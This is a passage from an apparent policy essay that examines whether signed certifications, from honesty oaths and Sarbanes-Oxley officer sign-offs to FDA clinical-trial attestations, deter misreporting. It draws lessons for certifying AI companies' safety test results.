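Still, the pattern fits the earlier point about vague safety frameworks. "No run in the attached register went over the limit" is probably a better statement for an officer to sign than "we take safety seriously". The oath also worked slightly better when people took it immediately before reporting their income than at the start of the session. That is a modest argument for having engineers sign for each test as they record it, rather than once a year.

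### From pennies to executives

A typical participant in the large experiment earned 49 pence and could gain 17 pence by reporting nothing. With no punishment, the formula just compares the gain G with the moral cost m, so the experiment shows that most people's moral cost is higher than 17 pence. It doesn't show how many would stay honest if lying earned them a million-dollar bonus. Zickfeld and colleagues warn that their setting has limited realism and that real taxes and incomes are much larger.

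*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021) tested a group a little closer to executives, students at a leading French business school. Each of 130 students saw the roll of a die and could lie about it to a partner. Some had first signed an oath to tell the truth. When a lie helped the student and hurt the partner, a third of those without an oath lied, and the oath reduced lying by 70%. When a lie helped both, 79% of those without an oath lied, and the oath had no significant effect.

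An executive who softens a bad test result may well see it as the second kind of lie, since it protects colleagues' jobs and gives customers a useful product sooner. But the shared lie also paid the student ten times as much, about €3 instead of 30 cents. The oath may have failed because the lie seemed harmless or because it paid better, and neither explanation is encouraging for certification by executives.

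The effect may be stronger outside the laboratory. An executive signs in public under her own name, whereas participants in the large experiment were anonymous, which may be why appeals to their character did so little. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who co-authored the study, says in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. Much of AI testing produces such information, and an engineer deciding whether to log a bad run usually has less to gain from lying than the chief executive does.

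However, lawyers often draft what an executive signs, and a statement she signs every quarter may come to feel like paperwork. Oaths can also backfire. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small benefit overall, but in one of its studies people who took the oath cheated more.

Even with the best wording in the large experiment, nearly one participant in five lied for a few pence. A certification law has to deter executives who resemble those participants, and for them it can rely on little more than the chance of detection, the chance of proof and the size of the penalty (p, q and F).

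## What Sarbanes-Oxley certifications changed

Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed US companies have signed certifications under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act since August 2002, so the Act is a long-running test of whether personal signatures deter misrepresentation. It is hard to compare the number of fraudulent accounts before and after the Act because, as Engebretson and Meier (2011) point out in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, companies don't announce their frauds and misstatements can go unnoticed for years. They instead surveyed accountants, bankers and other professionals. Accounting teachers were fairly optimistic about certification, while bankers had little confidence that it would improve company reports.

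Other researchers have looked for indirect signs of an effect, starting with the share prices of the companies whose officers swore first.

### What investors made of the oaths

If investors doubted a company's accounts and an oath reassured them, its share price should have risen when its officers signed. Researchers test this by estimating how the share price usually moves with the market, then checking whether it did better or worse than expected on the day of the oath.

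Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies they counted as due to respond to the SEC's order by 14 August 2002. They found no significant price reaction for companies that certified or for those that didn't, and called certification a "non-event". More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble. Haslem's explanation, in a university news story (Yeager's *FSU researcher*), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

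Paul Griffin and David Lont did find a market reaction, in a study that Griffin (2003) sent to the SEC. Share prices moved unusually far, up or down, around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes–Oxley and companies' first certified filings, compared with similar dates in earlier years. They argued that Bhattacharya and colleagues had missed this partly by including the days around certification in their measure of a normal day's movement.

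That is a reasonable criticism, but larger price movements don't show that investors felt reassured. Griffin himself told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) reports that a later version of the study also found no significant average gain or loss.

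Hirtle looked only at banks, because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. Across the 40 banks, the average stock gain on the day of certification was 0.2% to 0.3% and wasn't statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and banks that hadn't yet certified also rose that day. Investors may have taken the first two certifications as evidence that the other banks would certify too. When Hirtle added each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day, the average total was about 0.85% to 1%.

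Hirtle then checked the next 25 largest banks, which were too small for the SEC's order to cover, and found no significant gain on the same days. General good news about banking is therefore less likely to explain the result. Among the covered banks, the gains also tended to be larger at those whose assets were harder to judge. However, the sample was small, and she reached the larger estimate only after the simpler test had found nothing significant.

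Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found gains among certifying companies in general, contradicting Bhattacharya and colleagues. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, had used Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, or had been aggressive about when they counted revenue.

These studies don't settle whether the average company gained, but the gains researchers did find were concentrated in companies that investors had more reason to doubt. Outsiders have at least as much trouble judging an AI developer's unreleased models as they do judging a bank's loans, so an officer's oath might reassure them too. But share prices reflect only what investors believe, so a convincing liar could have produced the same gain by signing. Some of the officers who signed in August 2002 were lying. HealthSouth, a hospital company, was hiding an enormous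 fraud at the time.

### Cleaner accounts and worse decisions

A company that expects to miss analysts' profit forecast by a cent a share is tempted to adjust its figures, so when many companies just meet their forecasts, researchers suspect that some have done so. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies were less likely to just meet or beat forecasts for the second, third and fourth quarters after sections 302 and 906 took effect. The drop is consistent with certification making officers more careful, but other changes after the scandals could also have caused it.

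Managers can adjust profits in two ways. One is through accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. For example, a company that sells goods on credit must estimate how many customers won't pay, and a more optimistic estimate raises its reported profit. The other is to change the business itself, for instance by postponing repairs until next year. Researchers call this real earnings management because the company actually spends less this year.

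In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) studied both types of earnings management in 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. To detect suspicious accruals, they predicted each company's accruals from its sales growth and property, based on companies in the same industry and year. They treated the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation, although some of it could reflect honest judgments.

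Cohen and colleagues found that earnings manipulation through accruals rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Real earnings management, in which managers change business decisions to alter reported profit, declined before the Act and increased afterwards. Companies that had only just reached a profit target showed the same shift. They suggest that managers switched because an auditor or regulator is more likely to question an accounting entry than a business decision.

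The switch could make a company's accounts more accurate while harming the company. In a survey of managers that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

Requiring a signature makes a false statement riskier, but it doesn't remove the pressure to report good results. An officer who postpones repairs to raise profits can still truthfully certify the accounts. Similarly, the head of an AI company who wants a good safety score can replace a hard test with an easier one and truthfully certify the result.

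Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate the original study, with mixed success. They supported many of its findings, but the trends depended on some choices in the design of the analysis, and the tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act. The fall in accrual manipulation is therefore some evidence that the Act and the scandals changed reporting, but weaker evidence than the original study suggested.

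Cohen and colleagues also don't attribute the drop in accrual manipulation to the signature in particular. They say managers may have feared the Act's penalties, or the bad publicity and legal costs of a fraud accusation. Manipulation had been especially high just before the Act, so it might have fallen somewhat even without a new law.

### Officers' signatures and auditors' tests

Section 404 of Sarbanes–Oxley requires managers to assess the company's internal controls in its annual report. Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to give an opinion on whether those controls work.

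Not every company needs the auditor's opinion. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands got a temporary exemption, which became permanent in 2010 (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022, *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*). Congress later exempted many newly listed companies too, and in March 2020 the SEC changed the definitions that determine who needs the opinion (Anthony, *SEC Adopts Amendments To Accelerated And Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*). The chief executives and finance chiefs of exempt companies still have to sign certifications.

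Section 404 took effect in November 2004, more than two years after officers began certifying their companies' controls. Some companies disclosed material weaknesses, the most serious flaws in their controls, before auditors had to give an opinion on those controls. Ge and McVay (2005) studied companies that had disclosed such weaknesses since August 2002. The certification requirement therefore brought some problems to light, but this sample doesn't show how many other companies kept theirs hidden.

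Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, estimated how often companies with material weaknesses disclosed them in their section 404 reports. They studied companies that later corrected their published accounts and, as later evidence showed, had material weaknesses when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years. The rest had said their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

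Officers were also certifying these companies' reports, so the failure was not the auditors' alone. In about two-thirds of the cases, investors got no warning from either the certifications or the audit. But the sample leaves out companies that admitted a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error. Rice and Weber note that their results may not apply to companies that never had to correct their accounts, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of all weaknesses went unreported.

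Incentives seem to have affected whether companies reported weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort or the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where factory auditors became much more truthful under different rules about who chose them and how they were paid.

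Auditors who are required to examine a company's internal controls can still miss serious problems the first time. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies whose managers and auditors overlooked material weaknesses in their first section 404 reviews. The companies soon disclosed those weaknesses in amended reports.

### The price of an early warning

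A law meant to get officers to admit problems should treat them better when they do. Sarbanes–Oxley seems to have treated them worse, according to a study by Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu described in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. They followed 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness in advance and 525 had not, though 314 of the 525 acknowledged weaknesses when they corrected the accounts.

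The companies that had given a warning fared no better afterwards, and often worse. They were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, and 15% to 26% more likely to have a change of top managers. These estimates account for differences in the size and length of the misstatement and in the stock market's reaction to the correction. The pattern remained among cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting.

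The likely reason is that a company that has reported a weakness can't easily claim later that its managers didn't know about it, which helps the SEC prove its case. An officer who stays silent about a weakness, or never finds out about it, has a better defense. Critics of certification worry about this same incentive to remain ignorant, and the audits of controls didn't remove it.

Pozner and colleagues studied 752 corrections that 410 companies made to their accounts, comparing how often the companies replaced their chief executives before and after Sarbanes–Oxley. Companies exempt from section 404 became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive after announcing a correction, while companies subject to it became 26% less likely. Pozner and colleagues think that having to meet the stricter rules made a company look respectable, so its board felt less pressure to replace the chief executive.

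Companies with audited controls may instead have made mistakes that were easier to forgive. Either way, the signature can't easily explain the difference, because officers in both groups had to sign. If Pozner and colleagues are right, an audit requirement might also give an AI developer's chief executive some protection after a failure, even if the audit missed the problem.

In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Cunningham (2025) argued that officer certifications should count for more than "audit boilerplate" and called for a reassessment of section 404(b). The research supports criticism of internal-control audits, but it gives much less reason to rely on officers instead. Most of the companies with weak controls in Rice and Weber's sample said their controls worked, even though officers were signing certifications throughout that period.

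### How rarely officers face a charge

Officers have less reason to fear signing a false certification if the SEC rarely acts on one. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, found that the SEC had enforced section 302 in very few cases over more than two decades. They described enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index as "nearly nonexistent".

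From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing CEOs and CFOs of false certification, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It filed 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year alone. Most of the officers accused of false certification worked at small companies. In more than 20 years, the SEC apparently brought only one case in which knowingly false certification was the sole charge. It never brought a case solely over negligent false certification.

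Steinberg and Steinberg read section 302 as covering negligence as well as deliberate lies, so they argue that the SEC could do much more. In practice, the SEC usually adds the certification charge to a fraud case, which requires proof of wrongful conduct. The signature may still give the SEC some leverage, since many officers have settled certification claims based on alleged negligence. But if the SEC rarely brings the charge without alleging fraud, careless officers face little risk of being charged.

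Penalties can also be small. After the SEC acted over disclosure failures at Kiromic, the former chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and the former finance chief $20,000, according to Posner. The company paid no civil penalty because it had reported itself and cooperated. Fines of this size might worry the finance chief of a small company but would mean little to the head of a leading AI developer.

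The SEC has also become less active against misleading accounts in general. It started 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than the year before and a fifth of the average for the previous eight years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. Officers still sign the same certification, but they are probably less likely to be punished if it is false. A certification law for AI would likewise depend on the priorities of whoever runs the agency that enforces it.

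### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

The first major criminal test of certification was the trial of Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's founder and former chief executive. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion and of certifying accounts he knew were false. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him and were blaming him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

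Prosecutors had Scrushy's signature on the certification, and nobody seriously disputed that the accounts were false. But prosecutors still had to convince the jury that he knew, and the jury acquitted him. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers without a certification charge, because his fraud took place before that offense existed.

Certification didn't stop the fraud at HealthSouth, but it may have helped expose it by making a subordinate more willing to confess. Weston Smith, one of the company's finance chiefs, testified that he at first resisted signing its certification in August 2002. He eventually signed, but went to prosecutors the following March. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

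### How much fraud stays hidden

Few prosecutions could mean that officers have become honest. To judge that, we need to know how much fraud goes undetected, which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* using the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to inspect the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds at other companies. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could reveal these frauds but couldn't have prevented them.

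Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of it. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients must have missed some frauds. The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier research had found little difference between the two groups.

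The researchers estimate that about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%) and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval: 7% to 14%). They use the word "fraud" loosely, because companies settled the cases before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive investors.

These estimates mostly describe the problem that Sarbanes–Oxley was meant to solve, since the data end only a few years after it passed. They suggest that many executives accepted a one-in-three chance of being caught. An AI developer that lies about a safety test might be less likely to be caught, because few people outside the company see its test records, while listed companies publish detailed accounts that many investors have a financial reason to check.

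Dyck and colleagues also estimate that Sarbanes–Oxley would pay for itself if it prevented about one corporate fraud in ten. They put the cost of corporate fraud in 2004 at $254 billion and the yearly cost of complying with the Act at $19.9 billion. Preventing that much fraud seems achievable, but it would justify the Act as a whole rather than any particular part of it.

### Who finds it

An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), traced who had exposed known frauds. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC only 6%. No single group was responsible for more than a fifth of cases, and many of those who exposed fraud had only weak incentives to do so (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010).

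People and organizations with an explicit duty to look for fraud exposed only 35% of cases before Sarbanes–Oxley and slightly more than 50% afterwards. This is some evidence that the Act's reforms improved detection, and better auditing is a more natural explanation than officers' signatures. But signing could have helped indirectly if it made officers ask questions that led to an investigation.

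Employees' large role in exposing fraud matters for AI too, because engineers may be the only people who know that a company has hidden a test run. Dyck and colleagues found that cash rewards for exposing fraud against the government made people more likely to come forward without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Sub-certifications might bring out some of the same information, although an employee can also knowingly sign a false one.

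Many companies have adopted such internal signatures. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92% of the companies represented in its survey had a formal process for collecting them. The survey comes from an accounting firm and may not represent all listed companies. It does show that certification has changed the way many companies collect information, but a formal process doesn't guarantee that bad news reaches the executives who certify the company's reports.

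### Why the signature is hard to isolate

Certification arrived with several other reforms. Within about a year, Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Andersen lost its business, and Congress created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other work auditors could sell to their clients, and increased the penalties for fraud. Executives also saw well-known colleagues arrested. Any of these could have made companies more careful, so we can't infer from a fall in suspicious accounting after 2002 how much the signature contributed.

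Researchers usually estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies that had to follow it with similar ones that didn't. Section 302 left no obvious comparison group because it applied to large and small listed companies alike. The SEC's earlier order covered only the largest companies, so Hirtle could compare larger banks with smaller ones. Within weeks, the permanent rule extended certification to the other listed companies.

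Section 404 treated companies differently for much longer. Researchers can compare companies just above and below the $75 million threshold, which makes auditors' work easier to study than officers' signatures. Even so, the two groups may differ in ways that researchers can't measure.

Certification may have reassured some investors, and it probably contributed to more careful reporting, but no study here shows that the signature alone reduced fraud. The evidence that it failed to stop particular frauds is much clearer. The SEC rarely punished anyone for a false certificate, so it is also hard to attribute most of certification's effect to the threat of punishment.

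An AI law could produce better evidence by introducing certification for some developers a year before others, or for some kinds of tests before others. But with so few frontier developers, one unusual company could distort the result. Comparing many individual test reports would help, but only if someone had access to the records and could tell which reports were false.

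## What clinical trials show when reviewers see the data

Few outsiders see the records behind a certified financial report, so researchers use share prices and later corrections to infer whether signing made anyone more honest. Claims about clinical trials can be checked more directly. Doctors and drug companies sign statements about their trials, and the companies also send the underlying data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell the drug. Researchers have sometimes obtained those data and compared them with what the companies told the public.

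### What doctors and companies sign

A doctor who runs a drug trial under FDA rules, called an investigator, signs Form 1572. By signing, the investigator promises to follow the trial's written plan, supervise the work personally, report harmful side effects to the company, and keep accurate records that FDA inspectors can see. A willfully false statement on the form is a crime. But the investigator signs before the trial starts, so the form is mostly a promise about future conduct and does not cover the results.

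When the company applies to sell the drug, its representative certifies that the data in the application are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. Many submissions to the FDA also need Form 3674, which covers ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public trial registry. A 2007 law requires companies and researchers to register most drug trials there, except the earliest safety studies, and to post the results. The signer of Form 3674 ticks one of three boxes: the submission refers to no trials, the registry rules don't apply to the trials it refers to, or the rules apply and the company has met them. This statement is narrow and the FDA can check it against the registry, unlike an officer's claim to have followed a vague safety framework.

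### What the FDA gets besides signatures

A US drug application must include tables of each patient's data from the main trials. For every patient who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect, the company must also send the case report form, where trial staff recorded what happened to that patient. The FDA can ask for the other patients' forms. Data from trials that began after December 2016 must follow a standard electronic format, so reviewers can run the same checks on every company's files.

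The FDA also knows what the company planned to measure. According to *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application and specify their methods of analysis in advance. They must then report the results of those analyses, which FDA statisticians check against the raw data, so a company that said it would judge its drug by one depression score can't switch to a more favorable one after seeing the results.

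Inspectors visit a few of the clinics and compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years. But the FDA can choose sites where false data would do the most damage. In 2002 inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other investigator. The doctor had fabricated data and forged signatures, and later went to prison for fraud. Her promise to keep accurate records hadn't prevented the fraud, which came to light because inspectors could look at the files.

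### Certify or disclose

One FDA rule combines attestation and disclosure. Since 1999, a company that applies to sell a drug has had to account for the financial interests of the investigators who tested it. For each investigator, the company either certifies on Form 3454 that there are no reportable interests or discloses them on Form 3455, along with any steps it took to limit bias. Reportable interests include pay that depends on the trial's result, a patent on the drug, more than $50,000 of shares in a listed company that sponsored the trial, and more than $25,000 in other payments from the sponsor.

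The rule requires a company with nothing to disclose to say so in a signed statement. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell whether a blank meant that there were no conflicts or that nobody had asked. The FDA may refuse to review an application that contains neither this statement nor a disclosure. If an investigator does have a conflict, the FDA can audit that investigator's data, ask for more analysis, or disregard the study.

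The rule has worked less well in practice. It lets a company certify that it tried to get the information and couldn't. In January 2009 the inspector general reported that 42% of approved applications lacked some of the required financial information, and that FDA reviewers had left no record of examining any financial information for 31%. Only 1% of investigators had disclosed an interest. The FDA had no complete list of investigators, so it couldn't check whether conflicts were really that rare.

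### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

Antidepressant trials provide the clearest evidence of what a regulator sees that the public doesn't. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with the articles in medical journals. They had the reviews of the eight older drugs only because other colleagues had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

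| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

The published articles reported success in 48 of 51 trials (94%). The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful. In 11 articles, the main result the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a different, favorable result. Nine of the 11 left out the main result.

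The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. They worked better than a placebo on average in the full data, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the bias came from companies and researchers not submitting failed trials and how much came from journal editors rejecting them.

An officer could truthfully have certified most of the published numbers, but reviewers needed a complete list of trials, with the original plans, to see what was missing.

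A follow-up found that reporting had improved somewhat. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit about half as much as the older drugs'.

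Most of the remaining problem came from two drugs. The FDA's file on vilazodone contained seven trials, but only the two that succeeded appeared in journals. The FDA's reviewers approved the drug knowing about the five failures, which a doctor reading journals would have missed. For the two newest drugs, companies published every trial accurately.

Trial registration, the 2007 law and the embarrassment caused by the first study may all have helped. The follow-up can't separate their effects, and four drugs are a small sample.

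### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in 275 depressed adolescents, known as Study 329. Twenty-two people put their names as authors on the 2001 journal article, which implied that the drug was safe and effective for such patients. Internal documents released in a lawsuit later showed that a medical communications company had ghostwritten the article, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

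The FDA received the trial's results in an application and in 2002 concluded that the trial had failed. It did not approve Paxil for depressed children. But doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and GSK sent them copies of the article. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for misleading doctors about its trials in children. GSK settled, denying wrongdoing, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

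Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of the trial in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2015. They had access to the original case report forms for 34% of the patients, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System (TRS)*. The forms let them correct labels that had made side effects look milder, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidal behavior or thoughts. They concluded that the trial had shown neither that the drug worked nor that it was safe.

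A table of side effects would not have exposed those labels, because whoever compiled it had already chosen the words. The same could happen in an AI test if the developer's staff scored a dangerous answer as a "partial refusal" and reported only the totals. But reading the original records is slow. Le Noury and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 hours to review about a third of the forms from a single trial of modest size.

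### Tamiflu

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. An early review by Cochrane, a network of researchers who assess medical evidence, had supported that belief. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician pointed out that the review relied on a paper pooling ten of the manufacturer's trials, most of which had never been published in full. The reviewers then spent more than three years trying to get the data from the manufacturer, Roche.

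In 2013 Roche released its clinical study reports on Tamiflu, the long internal documents that set out each trial's plan, methods and results. Tom Jefferson and colleagues used them for a new Cochrane review in 2014, which covered 20 trials. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting, but found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

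The FDA had received Roche's data years earlier, and the label it approved already carried a warning that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Health officials could have read that warning before they bought their stockpiles.

Researchers still disagreed after gaining access to the evidence. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues analyzed data on individual patients, which the Cochrane team did not have, from the same research program. They looked mainly at patients with confirmed flu and found fewer chest complications and hospital admissions among those who took the drug. A foundation paid for that work with a grant from Roche, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the result wrong. Other researchers can at least examine both teams' choices, such as whether to count patients who turned out not to have flu.

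### False data at an anesthesia journal

The Tamiflu dispute was over how to interpret real data, but raw records can also show that someone made the data up. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examines all 526 randomized trials that the journal received from February 2017 to March 2020. Carlisle, one of the journal's editors, had a spreadsheet of individual patients' measurements for 153 of them and judged that 67 (44%) contained false data. For the other 373, he had only the manuscript and supporting documents, and judged that 6 (2%) did.

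"False" here includes copied blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations, so the false data in some of the 67 trials may have been honest mistakes. Carlisle called 40 of them "zombie" trials because he thought the problems were bad enough to invalidate them. In one spreadsheet, columns repeated the same sequences of numbers. The researchers said an uncredited medical student had invented the data.

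The gap between 44% and 2% overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, because the journal did not request them at random. At first Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only if a trial looked suspicious, which happened for 16 of the first 314. From early 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets at submission if a trial came from one of the seven countries that sent the most manuscripts, including China, Egypt and India.

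Carlisle's figures allow two fairer comparisons. The first leaves out the period before March 2019, when suspicion prompted the requests for spreadsheets. After that, he found false data in 59 of 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%) and 2 of 75 without (3%), although many of the trials without spreadsheets came from other countries. The second compares trials from the same country before and after the change. He flagged 4 of 47 Chinese trials before it and 23 of 49 after, and 2 of 61 South Korean trials before it and 5 of 26 after. Fabrication is unlikely to have risen so sharply in one spring, so the spreadsheets probably account for much of the increase.

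These are still one editor's judgments, and he knew where each trial came from. Carlisle acknowledges that he may have been biased against some countries, and that he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials from the later period and also concluded that identifying a problematic trial often depends on having the patients' data. The study drew on the journal's earlier investigations, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the journal asked for data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers, rather than selecting trials by suspicion or country.

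Researchers who put their names to a paper vouch for it, sometimes without having seen the evidence. Carlisle recalls two retracted Covid-19 papers that relied on confidential patient records from the company Surgisphere. Only one author had access to those records, so the others had no way to check them. The authors withdrew the papers because they could "no longer vouch for" the data.

### A registry with almost no fines

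The public registry was supposed to make missing trials visible. Under the 2007 law, the results of most registered drug trials are due within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The government didn't publish detailed rules until 2016, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine an offender more than $10,000 a day.

By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 1,722 of them (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least punctual, with 31.4% reporting on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors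 ignored the law because regulators didn't seem to be enforcing it.

Form 3674 did little to prevent this. A company signs it when it sends something to the FDA, which is often before a trial's results are due. A university that tests an approved drug may never have to send the FDA anything.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a warning called a pre-notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the agency had sent 232 since 2013. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can then fine the sponsor if the violation isn't corrected within 30 days. In July 2026 the agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, contained eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines.

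Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that still refused to comply, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covered. The figure was 36.2% in 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs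 over lack of trial data reporting*).

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, say that missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible are more common causes of missing results. Missing results leave the same gap in the record whatever the cause, but if Wicks and Clissold are right, naming one person who must file the results could help more than a threat of perjury.

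European rules also allow fines for missing results, but many trials in France still miss the registry. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, of the trials completed there in 2021, 69% of those run by private sponsors and only 21% of those run by public bodies had results in a registry within three years.

### A reader who has to decide

Drug companies that are late in publishing a summary of a drug's trial results still send the FDA far more detailed data when they seek approval to sell it. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year, on average, to appear in public. Some of those studies may not have fallen under the one-year rule, but the FDA didn't have to press companies for the data it needed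 for its approvals.

Unlike a prosecutor pursuing a false certificate, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug without proving what anyone knew. A company whose application has a gap loses the sales it was hoping for.

Medical journals had a similar power. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. According to the 2022 study by Turner and colleagues, registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, well before Congress made registration compulsory for most drug trials. The policy has weakened since, because many journals that claim to follow it still publish trials registered late or not at all.

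The FDA also gets better results when it asks a company for a particular study and expects the results. When it approves a drug, it often tells the company to run further trials. Companies completed these trials for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026).

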